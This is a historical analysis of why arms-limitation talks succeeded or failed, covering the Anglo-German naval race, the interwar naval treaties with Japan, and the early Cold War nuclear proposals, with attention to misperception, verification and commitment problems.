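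Britain wanted Germany to cut its naval programme, which a new bill was about to enlarge. Germany wanted colonies and, above all, a neutrality treaty. Its first draft said that if either country went to war, the other would observe at least benevolent neutrality and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain offered only to promise that it would not attack Germany unprovoked or join any combination formed to do so. Bethmann Hollweg then narrowed his demand to wars in which Germany was not the aggressor. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the mission, recounts that Britain still refused. The narrower wording left open who would decide which side was the aggressor, and in August 1914 the German government claimed to be defending itself against Russia.

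### The building holiday and the 16 to 10 ratio

Winston Churchill, who became First Lord of the Admiralty in 1911, tried to avoid bargaining. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* records his speech of 18 March 1912, in which he said Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in dreadnoughts as long as Germany kept to its existing navy law, and would add two ships for every extra one Germany added. If Germany built none of the three ships he expected it to start in 1913, Britain would drop its own five, and neither country would have to sign anything to take this "holiday".

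The holiday would not have made Germany's position worse. Suppose Britain starts with 16 dreadnoughts and Germany with 10. If both build, Britain will have 21 and Germany 13, which puts Germany eight ships behind. If neither builds, Germany stays six behind, and the ratio is almost the same.

The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913 and again that October, when he proposed that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Germany discouraged further public mention of the idea, and in February 1914 Tirpitz said that Berlin would reject even a formal proposal. Maurer writes that Germany wanted a political understanding that improved its strategic position before it would limit its shipbuilding.

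Tirpitz had seemed more accommodating a year earlier. On 6 February 1913 he told the Reichstag's budget committee that a "sensible agreement" on naval strength would be welcome, and mentioned a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German. The New York Times' *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (1913) treated this as a triumph for Churchill. *Limiting the Fleets*, a cable report printed in New Zealand, also said Germany was ready to accept Churchill's offer. British MPs asked whether the competition could now end. In the reply recorded in Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany*, the government welcomed the friendly tone of the German discussions and put off commenting on the ratio.

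Churchill's ratio of 16 to 10 was very close to Tirpitz's original target of two to three, which equals 15 to 10 in Britain's favour, but Churchill had never offered his ratio as a permanent limit. It covered only new dreadnoughts, and he had told the Commons that it was too low for the navy as a whole. Britain could accept it for the time being because it had many more older battleships. As those lost their value, he said, the ratio would have to rise. A treaty that fixed the ratio at 16 to 10 would therefore have given Germany more than Churchill had offered.

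Historians disagree about whether Churchill meant the naval holiday seriously. Bönker considers such proposals pure propaganda once the 1912 talks had failed, while Maurer thinks Churchill sincerely wanted to stop the race. Maurer's evidence suggests that Churchill had both motives. In May 1914 Churchill wanted to visit Tirpitz at Kiel to discuss the holiday, smaller ships, less concentrated fleets and mutual inspections. He admitted to colleagues that he expected no agreement on the holiday, and he hoped to use the talks to defend his naval budget against critics in his own party. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, and Asquith stopped him from going.

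### Was the 1909 scare a misperception?

In March 1909 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, told the Commons that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912. Balfour thought 21 likely and 25 possible. In April 1912 Germany had nine in service: the four battleships of the Nassau class, three of the Helgoland class, and the battlecruisers *Von der Tann* and *Moltke*. A few weeks earlier Churchill had told the Commons that Britain had more dreadnoughts than any other two powers.

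McKenna had some grounds for concern. In two years, Germany had gone from almost no slips able to hold a dreadnought to 14. He had also heard that firms were already making guns and armour for four ships before their official starting date. He said that Germany would reach 17 only if it sped up its programme, and that Britain could not take risks.

But the evidence did not show that the ships would be ready early. Later that month, McKenna said that the Admiralty had known since the winter of 1907–8 that Krupp's works and the shipyards were expanding (Hansard, 1909). Germany needed that capacity to carry out its published law of 1908 on time, so the new slips and workshops were weak evidence of a plan to build faster. Churchill and the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, checked the Admiralty's figures and concluded that four new ships would be enough. The government eventually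 built eight.

McKenna's doubts about the pace of German building were reasonable, but the widespread belief that Germany was secretly racing ahead was a misperception. It cost Britain a lot of money, but it does not explain why there was no treaty. Germany had refused mutual reductions before the scare began. The 1912 talks failed over British neutrality and Germany's new navy bill, and by then the British knew they were well ahead.

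German leaders had exaggerated fears of their own. The historian Jonathan Steinberg described a "Copenhagen complex", a fear that the Royal Navy would destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807. They also distrusted Churchill's offers. Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, reported that they kept suspecting Churchill had "something up his sleeve". They were partly right, since Churchill hoped to gain at home from a German refusal. Germany would probably have refused a minister it trusted more, though perhaps more politely.

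### Why Britain would not pay Germany's price

Britain had a strong structural reason to keep its naval lead. McKenna told the Commons that losing foreign trade would be a "vital blow" to Britain but only an inconvenience to any other country. A defeat in home waters would end the war. Germany already had a far stronger army than Britain, so an equal fleet would have left Britain vulnerable to invasion as well as blockade. Any British government would have found it hard to accept naval equality with Germany, even if it trusted Germany.

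The same reasoning made neutrality too dangerous for Britain. If Britain stood aside while Germany defeated France and Russia, Germany could then spend much less on its army and more on ships. Britain could not rely on Germany to keep an earlier promise to limit its fleet after such a victory, which is a commitment problem. British ministers could therefore have refused to promise neutrality even if they believed Bethmann Hollweg was sincere.

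Germany's position between France and Russia explains why Bethmann Hollweg wanted British neutrality, but it does not explain the fleet well. A country with strong land powers on both sides needs an army first, and battleships took money from the army while pushing Britain closer to France and Russia. Tirpitz and the Kaiser insisted on the fleet, even though Bethmann Hollweg and successive treasury officials wanted to limit naval spending.

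### Ambition and the Reichstag

Bönker writes that Tirpitz had an effective veto over any naval agreement. When Tirpitz and the chancellor disagreed over armaments, the Kaiser consistently sided with Tirpitz. But Tirpitz still needed the Reichstag's money. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became its largest party in the elections of January 1912. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned that year rather than accept more naval spending. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that heavy taxes and the general wish for an understanding with England would prepare the way for Churchill's plans. He thought the Reichstag had become less hostile to a naval holiday.

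A one-year pause was therefore dangerous to Tirpitz even if Britain kept its word, because the Reichstag might not vote to resume building. It could also have put shipyard workers out of a job. This is evidence that domestic politics hindered an agreement, but not everyone in Germany was pressing for more ships. Many deputies wanted fewer. Tirpitz (1920) recalled in *England and the German Fleet* that in 1905–6 the Kaiser, influenced by a Navy League campaign, had wanted more ships than Tirpitz himself did. Tirpitz wrote this after Germany's defeat, when he had good reason to present himself as moderate.

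Some people in Britain also opposed a deal. Conservatives mocked the naval holiday, and Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought it highly dangerous to negotiate with "so unscrupulous an adversary". But many Liberals wanted savings, and a German cut would have made it easier for the British government to make one too.

Historians differ over how much weight to give these causes. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), places the naval race within a longer shift of economic power towards Germany, and sees Britain as defending an order that Germany wanted to change. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, also attributes the failure to conflicting aims, because Britain wanted to remove the threat from the German fleet and Germany wanted a powerful fleet. According to Bönker, scholars of German policy still treat the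 challenge to Britain as serious, while many historians of the Royal Navy think it mattered less to British planning than older accounts suggest. Bönker agrees with the naval historians that Britain worried more about France and Russia until after 1906.

### Why the race eased without a treaty

Germany had already scheduled part of the slowdown. Its 1908 naval law provided for four capital ships a year for four years and two a year after that. The 1912 law added only a few ships, and Germany passed no further naval increase before the war.

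Churchill's policy gave Germany little reason to build more battleships. Suppose Britain has 16 ships and Germany has 10. If Germany adds two and Britain replies with four, Germany will have spent its money only to end up eight ships behind instead of six. Britain could also start its reply before the German ships were finished, so Germany gained little by starting first. Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He argues that leaders on both sides came to see that they gained from mutual restraint, and that Churchill followed a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy of responding in kind to the other side's restraint or building.

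It is hard to tell how much this strategy contributed to the easing. Germany was also short of money, and a growing number of critics wanted the army to come first. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz himself thought that building more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, although the Kaiser still wanted them. When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26. The 16 to 10 ratio Tirpitz had mentioned would have limited Britain to about 42 against Germany's 26, so Germany ended up worse off without it.

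Britain and Germany remained rivals even when they showed restraint in shipbuilding. The Royal Navy continued to plan a blockade of Germany, and Germany still wanted British neutrality in a war on the Continent.

### Would better information or monitoring have produced a treaty?

Britain and Germany would probably have failed to agree on a limit even if each had known the other's true aims. Germany would have learned that Britain had no plan to attack it, which might have weakened Tirpitz's case at home. But Britain would have learned that Tirpitz wanted the fleet partly to extract concessions from it, and would have had even less reason to accept a higher ratio of German to British battleships.

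Better monitoring would not have been enough to secure a limit either. Inspectors in German shipyards could have calmed the scare of 1909, and Churchill thought in 1914 that mutual visits would reduce suspicion. But Germany rejected the naval holiday because it did not want the limit, and no inspector could have assured Britain of how Germany would behave after defeating France.

Both answers are no, which suggests that the talks failed because the two countries' aims conflicted, and that Tirpitz's hold over German policy made the conflict worse. This conclusion depends on treating the aims of Tirpitz and the Kaiser as Germany's. If Bethmann Hollweg had controlled the navy, he might well have accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for better relations with Britain. But he would still have asked for British neutrality, and Britain would still have had good reason to refuse.

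## Why did naval limits succeed in 1922 and end in 1936?

In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, something Britain and Germany had failed to do before the First World War. France and Italy joined them. The three main powers met again to limit smaller warships, failing at Geneva in 1927 and succeeding at London in 1930. Japan walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. Warships were about as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, so ease of monitoring can't explain why the four conferences ended differently.

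### How Washington produced a treaty

All three governments wanted to spend less on ships. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had planned a much bigger fleet, but in 1919 he admitted to a parliamentary committee that Japan could not keep up with the United States. The historian Sadao Asada writes in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that Kato thought a continued race would ruin Japan financially, and that its best defence was to avoid war with the United States through diplomacy. In Britain, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Prime Minister David Lloyd George had ordered his new navy minister to cut spending whatever the admirals thought.

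Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing to scrap 66 ships. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) notes that the ships included four British battleships whose construction had not begun and the Japanese *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped pay for. Hughes also offered to give up much of the American building programme.

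The resulting treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy got 1.67 each, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). The powers also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years and to restrict new fortifications on their Pacific possessions.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and Hughes offered 60. The difference mattered to both navies for the same reason. The Japanese had concluded, from intelligence that included a confidential American war plan, that the American fleet would need an advantage of at least 1.5 to 1 to cross the Pacific and win. A Japanese fleet at 70 per cent would hold the American advantage to 1.43 to 1, which was too small, while one at 60 per cent would allow 1.67 to 1, which was enough. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the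 Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, said that planners in any country who started from the same premises would reach the same conclusions.

The American and Japanese navies could understand each other correctly and still disagree about the ratio between their fleets. A ratio that let the American fleet reach the Philippines would also let it reach Japan, so no ratio could keep both the Philippines and Japan safe.

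Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent of American naval strength in return for a freeze on fortifying American bases in the Philippines and Guam, which he thought mattered more than the exact ratio. Without good bases, the American fleet would arrive weaker. If, for illustration, it lost a tenth of its strength on the way, 10 ships would fight like 9, and their advantage over Japan's 6 would fall to three to two. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the American navy, concluded that the treaties left the Philippines open to attack, but Hughes went ahead anyway. Fanning thinks he probably realised that Americans would never pay to defend the islands.

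### What the intercepted telegrams were worth

Hughes also knew how far Japan would compromise, because a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley had broken Japan's diplomatic code shortly before the conference. The U.S. Army says Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. According to the NSA's *Yardley and Yap*, the messages showed that Tokyo would accept a lower limit than its negotiators were asking for.

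Hughes learned from the telegrams the lowest ratio Japan would accept, but not whether its aims were peaceful. Suppose that getting 60 per cent instead of conceding 70 was a gain of 1 for the United States, and that a Japanese walkout would be a loss of 4. Holding out would then make sense only if the chance of a walkout was below one in five. A negotiator who has read the other side's instructions can be much surer that the chance is that low.

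The codebreakers may still have made little difference to the result. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided to accept Hughes's plan almost as soon as he heard it. Hughes also had other evidence that Japan was flexible. In a November 1921 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he quoted a press report that Kato wanted a ratio only "slightly greater than 60 percent". Another telegram in the State Department records, sent from Tokyo, reported that the Japanese government had taken the question away from its naval experts and was determined not to be isolated.

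Hughes also had a weakness, because he doubted that the American public would accept heavy spending on arms. Congress might therefore never have paid for all the ships he was offering to give up, and Kato might have bargained harder if he had been sure of this.

### Misreadings that did not stop the deal

Both sides misread each other in 1921. Fanning, citing the historian William Braisted, notes that American planners seem never to have considered that Japan might be building ships in response to the large American programme of 1916. Asada says Japan was doing so. An American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought the Japanese had arrived with a hidden plan and that the argument over ratios was "a cloud of dust". But Hughes's proposal had stunned the Japanese delegation and bitterly divided it.

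Kato Kanji believed that Britain and the United States were working together to coerce Japan, and he wired his objections to Tokyo without telling his chief, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo. Kato Tomosaburo had seen much the same negotiations, but he told Tokyo that the coercion was a fantasy. Kato Kanji was partly right, since the Americans were reading Japan's telegrams and using them to bargain harder. But the navy minister had already secured Tokyo's approval through a separate channel, and he overruled Kato Kanji.

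The political settlement also made the naval limits easier for Japan to accept. The powers promised to respect China's territory and to give each other equal commercial access there, but *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922* (Hattori, 2021) shows that Japan kept its existing treaty rights in southern Manchuria. Japan mainly wanted to keep what it had, and the other powers let it, whereas Germany before 1914 had asked Britain for a promise of neutrality that Britain could not safely give.

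### Why Britain and the United States fell out over cruisers

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. France wanted a large submarine force, and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it used against submarines. The treaty only capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches. American planners soon wanted ships built to those limits, and the competition moved to cruisers.

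The British and Americans hardly expected to fight each other, but at Geneva in 1927 they could not agree on cruiser limits because they needed different ships. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted large cruisers with a range of 10,000 miles. Britain wanted many smaller ones to protect its trade. Admiral Jellicoe calculated that Britain needed 70 cruisers, 25 with the battle fleet and 45 on the trade routes. With 12 of those 45 refitting or refuelling at any time, each of the other 33 would have to guard about 2,500 miles of sea.

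The Americans wanted equal cruiser tonnage, which would have left Britain with either too few cruisers or too many heavy American ones facing it. Britain planned to have 15 heavy cruisers and 55 light ones. At 10,000 tons for each heavy cruiser and 7,500 for each light one, it would need 562,500 tons. The Americans proposed a limit of 400,000 tons for each country, under which Britain could have its 15 heavy cruisers but only 33 light ones. If the limit rose to 562,500 tons for both countries, however, the United States could build 56 heavy cruisers against Britain's 15.

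Trust between the British and American governments was not enough to settle what a fair limit was. Japan made agreement even harder. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, warned that if the United States built many large cruisers, Japan would build more in response, and Britain would have to follow.

The delegates also misunderstood each other. After one angry meeting, the British thought that Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, was more willing to compromise than his naval advisers, but he had been responsible for the tough line himself. His advisers did later talk him out of offering to accept fewer heavy cruisers. One of them, Frank Schofield, thought that the United States could "quite well afford to break up the conference." In London, Winston Churchill argued that failure would do Britain no harm because the Americans would probably build only about ten cruisers.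 Because the two governments had so little to fear from each other, neither had much reason to overrule its admirals, as Hughes and Kato Tomosaburo had overruled theirs in Washington.

American shipbuilders, who stood to lose up to $54 million in orders, hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the conference as a journalist. He gave reporters anti-British material, but Fanning concludes that he made little difference.

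### London, 1930: a treaty and a backlash

The next conference, in London, set a separate limit on heavy cruisers. This dealt with part of the problem at Geneva, because Britain could have more light cruisers without letting the United States build the same tonnage in heavy ones. The British and Americans reached a compromise in the opening weeks, but agreement with Japan took nearly two more months.

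Japan again wanted 70 per cent of American strength. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes a compromise in which Japan accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and got about 70 per cent in smaller warships as a whole. Japan's delegates signed the treaty on 22 April 1930.

Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) traces how opposition to limits grew in the Japanese navy after 1922, especially on the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. The treaty itself helped create this opposition. The navy cut its officer corps, and in 1922 the Naval Academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination plot of May 1932 came from the classes most affected by these cuts.

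Kato Tomosaburo wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the General Staff firmly under the minister's control, but he died in August 1923 before he could do either. Earlier that year, Kato Kanji's allies had helped write a new national defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and called a clash with it inevitable. Yet the fleet and base limits had just made it nearly impossible for either navy to attack across the Pacific.

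Kato Kanji, chief of the General Staff by 1930, tried to appeal to the emperor against the London treaty, and the navy claimed that the government had infringed the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces by signing it. An assassin later shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. Fanning says Hamaguchi's death contributed to the fall of Japan's last liberal cabinet before 1945. After that, any Japanese leader who wanted to renew the limits had reason to fear for his life.

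### Why Japan demanded parity

At the second London conference, Japan asked for parity, meaning the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and Japan left on 15 January 1936.

Equal fleets would have given Japan an advantage in the Pacific. If Britain and Japan each had 10 battleships and Britain had to keep 5 in Europe, Japan would outnumber Britain two to one in Asian waters. The United States had two oceans to defend, and its ships would have had to cross the Pacific to fight near Japan.

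Japan's own planners had said for years that 70 per cent would be enough for defence, so the demand for parity is hard to explain by fear alone. National pride also played a part. In 1921 Kato Kanji had already argued that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, and that 70 per cent was a concession. A navy study of 1923, by contrast, treated parity as an opening bid that Japan could lower, but in 1936 Japan left the talks instead of lowering it.

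Japan's aims had changed as well. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, going far beyond the rights the other powers had left it in 1922. A larger fleet would make it harder for Britain or the United States to interfere with further Japanese expansion in China. Both countries would have been right to see naval parity as a threat, even if some Japanese officers sincerely wanted it for defence.

### Did the limits last because spies could check them?

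Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties worked because governments could monitor them without inspectors. Shipyards usually built battleships in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal a new one long before it was ready. In 1932 the British Admiralty told the cabinet that there could be "no real doubt" about how many ships a country had or how big their guns were. It admitted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but thought they would matter little.

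Armies and air forces were much harder to check than navies. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly. Governments discussed limits on these forces through the 1920s and at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. France insisted on inspections because otherwise it could not be sure that Germany remained weaker. It had reason to think inspections would work, since Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the war.

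Britain resisted inspections because they would reveal how run down its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman present this as a case of the transparency-security trade-off, but it doesn't quite fit their model, in which the danger is that the inspecting state will use its findings in a war or an arms race. Part of Britain's fear was that France, which it had promised to defend against Germany, would stop believing in that promise.

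Inspections would not have settled the dispute over German arms either, even if they had been perfect. France wanted limits that kept Germany weaker, and Hitler's government, which took power in 1933, wanted to rearm.

Coe and Vaynman also mention that spies might have been able to check a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because they would not have had to tell a truck factory from a tank factory. The cost to the powers' economies would have been enormous.

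The failure at Geneva in 1927 is a bigger problem for Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts a deal whenever spying is good enough to deter cheating. Cruisers were nearly as visible as battleships, and nobody blamed the breakdown on verification. The pre-war battleship talks had also failed. Their model assumes that each state knows how much the other values a deal, so it leaves out most of the haggling over terms that made the cruiser talks fail.

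Japanese evasion is another test of their argument. Japan built several heavy cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Even a 10 per cent breach could matter because the fleet ratios left little room for error. If Japan had built every ship 10 per cent too heavy and turned all the extra weight into fighting strength, its fleet would have risen from 60 to 66 per cent of American strength. The American advantage would have fallen from 1.67 to 1 to about 1.52 to 1, almost down to the 1.5 to 1 that the Americans thought they needed.

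From 1937, when the limits no longer applied, Japan built the giant battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* behind screens and kept the size of their guns secret. The Admiralty had been too confident five years earlier. The treaties limited both the number and the size of ships, and spies could count ships reliably but could not always measure them. Still, the naval limits ended because Japan gave notice and left openly, not because of cheating. Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the collapse to political change in Japan and Germany.

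### Would more trust or better monitoring have changed the result?

The 1922 treaty would probably have succeeded even if the powers had trusted each other less. The Japanese had seen American plans for a war against them, and American officers already worried about a Japanese attack in the Pacific. The treaty required little trust because neither side could build a battleship in secret and the freeze on bases made an attack across the ocean harder.

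If battleships had been easy to hide, the treaty would probably have failed. Each power would have wanted inspectors in the other's shipyards, and the American navy thought it would lose more from such visits than it would gain. It especially feared that the Japanese would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. The treaty succeeded by changing what each side could gain from cheating or attacking, which supports the structural explanation.

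At Geneva, Britain and the United States knew that neither was planning to attack the other, and each could count the other's cruisers. They disagreed because geography gave them different needs, and because failure seemed unlikely to do much harm. Two friendly states can therefore fail to agree even when neither misperception nor fear of cheating is the obstacle.

Japan objected to the ratio, not to suspected cheating, so better monitoring would not have kept it in the treaties in 1936. Knowledge of each side's true aims would probably not have kept it in either. Japan would have learned that the United States was not planning an unprovoked attack, but also that it did oppose Japanese expansion in China. Britain and the United States would have learned that Japan meant to keep Manchuria, and would have had even less reason to offer it parity.

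Misperception helped the treaties' opponents gain control of the Japanese navy. Kato Kanji's belief that war was inevitable went beyond the evidence he had in 1923, and it became official policy while the treaties still protected Japan. If Kato Tomosaburo had lived and carried out his reforms, the navy might have kept supporting the limits for longer. But he could not have stopped the army from taking Manchuria, and the naval agreement probably would not have lasted many years after that.

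## Why did the nuclear talks of 1946 to 1963 achieve so little?

Between 1946 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed abolishing the atomic bomb, opening their territory to each other's aircraft, and ending nuclear tests. They agreed only on a partial test ban, which let both keep testing underground. The naval powers of the 1920s could limit battleships because spies could count them, but an atomic bomb is small enough to hide, and most of the steps in making one also serve civilian nuclear power.

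### Two plans to abolish the bomb

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman's administration asked a board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world might control them. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the board thought inspection alone would not work. The board proposed that an international authority own and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what a government meant to do with it.

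The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered to give up the American bombs once the control system was working and punishments were in place. He also insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

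Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and would pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June. Gromyko left the methods of control to a committee and defended the veto.

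| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States ban the making and use of atomic bombs |
| **Next** | It takes over dangerous plants, and punishments come into force without a veto | The United States destroys its bombs |
| **Last** | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its know-how | States set up a system of control, and the veto remains |

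At the end of December, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The Soviet veto kept the plan from going further. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

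### Neither side could afford to go first

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, argued that the United States could not give up the bomb in one step. It had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted a detailed schedule to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them." The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, but they agreed to add a section on stages. They assured Americans that every operating plant would be in the United States during the transition, so the country would be ahead if the system broke down.

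Moscow had good reason to refuse Baruch's plan. It required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Washington would then have had less reason to finish the deal. Baruch had also made the American contribution subject to US "constitutional processes", so Congress could hold it up.

Suppose that in game 2 completed disarmament is worth 4 to each side and an arms race is worth 2. If one side stops halfway, when the other is already exposed, the side that stops gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under the American plan the Soviet Union goes first, so it should agree only if it thinks the United States is at least 50 per cent likely to finish. But the United States would get 5 by stopping and only 4 by finishing. Under the Soviet plan the United States goes first and faces the same problem. Each side therefore has good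 reason to reject the plan that makes it go first, even if both prefer completed disarmament to a race and neither misreads the other.

Smaller steps might have helped. The Soviet Union had accepted the general idea of stages in December 1945, in return for a close link between the new commission and the Security Council. Bush thought clearly defined stages could make other countries more confident that the United States would give up its monopoly. But some of the steps were irreversible. A government cannot make a uranium deposit secret again after foreign surveyors have mapped it, although it can rebuild a bomb it has scrapped.

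Better detection would not have solved this, because the danger in the transition was that one side would openly refuse to take the next step. Detection would not be enough once the system was running, either. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The seizure would be obvious, but someone would still have to stop it, which is why Baruch wanted to remove the veto. Without the veto, the Soviet Union, which had one supporter on a commission of twelve, could expect the majority to act against it. The veto may have mattered less than either side claimed, since punishing a great power by force would have meant war with or without a vote.

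### Stalin had already decided to build a bomb

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces cables showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, both followed the talks closely. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The next month Molotov suggested calling for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

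This apparent concession changed neither the order of steps nor the veto. In the later talks, Soviet negotiators would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but not permanent inspectors, and they said almost nothing about how to find hidden plants. Gromyko had already said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, an August 1946 press report in Papers Past.

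According to the introduction to the cables, Stalin's attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement possible or desirable. He also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

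Gromyko's two remarks suggest different causes. If Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, no order of steps could have satisfied both sides. But if he wanted one because he expected Truman to keep his, the commitment problem was decisive. That expectation fitted the evidence, because American officials had designed the transition to preserve their lead for as long as possible. We can't tell which explanation is right from a recollection made so long afterwards.

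Knowing each other's real aims would probably not have saved the talks. Washington would have learned that Stalin had a bomb programme and did not intend to stop it, and would have held on to its own bombs more firmly. Making cheating easier to detect would not have been enough either. A deal that neither side could gain from abandoning halfway might have worked, but only if Stalin wanted a bomb solely because Truman had one.

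### Open Skies would have shown more than it needed to

In 1955 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, known as Open Skies, to let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The flights could have warned each side of preparations for an attack and made later limits easier to check, though the proposal would not itself have limited any weapons.

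The Soviet Union refused, saying the flights would be used for spying, as they could have been. American officials had noticed the same problem in 1951, when, as Coe and Vaynman show, CIA analysts studied what a general inspection system would reveal. The analysts expected both sides to pick up "collateral" information about matters outside the agreement, such as the quality of weapons and the state of the economy. They thought the United States would gain relatively more, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and Americans knew less about it, but that the Soviet Union would gain heavily on atomic research.

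Photographs that reassure one government can also help it choose targets. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and its rival knows where 5 of them are. If a surprise attack destroys four-fifths of the missiles the rival can find, 16 survive. If the rival has photographed all 20, only 4 survive. A country with 200 missiles, all photographed, would still have 40 left, probably enough to deter an attack. The weaker country therefore has more to fear from being photographed, even if both send the same number of aircraft.

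The American offer of Open Skies may not have been wholly sincere. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. They do not say that Open Skies was such a proposal, but because the United States sometimes did this, a Soviet refusal is weak evidence that only Moscow objected to being inspected.

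Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fear the photographs if they had been sure that the United States would never attack, but they would have needed to be sure of future presidents too. Even without that confidence, they might have accepted the flights if the cameras could have shown preparations for war without showing targets. No aircraft of the time could photograph one without the other, so the structural explanation fits Open Skies well.

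### How Soviet secrecy produced the missile gap

Secrecy left the United States guessing about Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This supposed lead was called the missile gap. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting about his missiles. American intelligence services disagreed about the numbers, and the Air Force generally gave the highest estimates.

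By the early 1960s American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show that it had deployed only a few intercontinental missiles, so the missile gap favored the United States.

The Soviet Union had a structural motive for secrecy, because a small force is safest when the enemy can't find it. But a hidden force of 20 missiles can look much like a hidden force of 200, so it can frighten a rival just as much. Khrushchev didn't need to boast to protect his missiles. He boasted because he also hoped to gain influence from a force he didn't have.

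The American error was partly reasonable. The evidence was thin enough to justify a wide range of estimates, but analysts who were confident of a large Soviet lead misperceived the situation. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding the large force that pessimists expected, which was some evidence against it.

To see how much it could be worth, suppose an analyst thinks the Soviet Union is equally likely to have ten missile sites or two, and that flights have a one-in-four chance of spotting each site. If there are ten, the flights will miss them all about 6 per cent of the time. If there are two, they will miss both about 56 per cent of the time. After the flights find nothing, the chance that there are ten sites falls from 50 per cent to

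0.056 / (0.056 + 0.563) = 0.09.

An analyst who assumes that the missiles must be in the areas nobody has photographed will lower the estimate much less. That assumption could be right, but it lets the analyst keep the original belief despite almost any evidence short of complete coverage.

The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so knowing Soviet aims would not have corrected it. Better monitoring did correct it, but no missile limit followed for years, partly because the Soviet Union was now visibly behind. Coe and Vaynman note that a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile and bomber forces would have left the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

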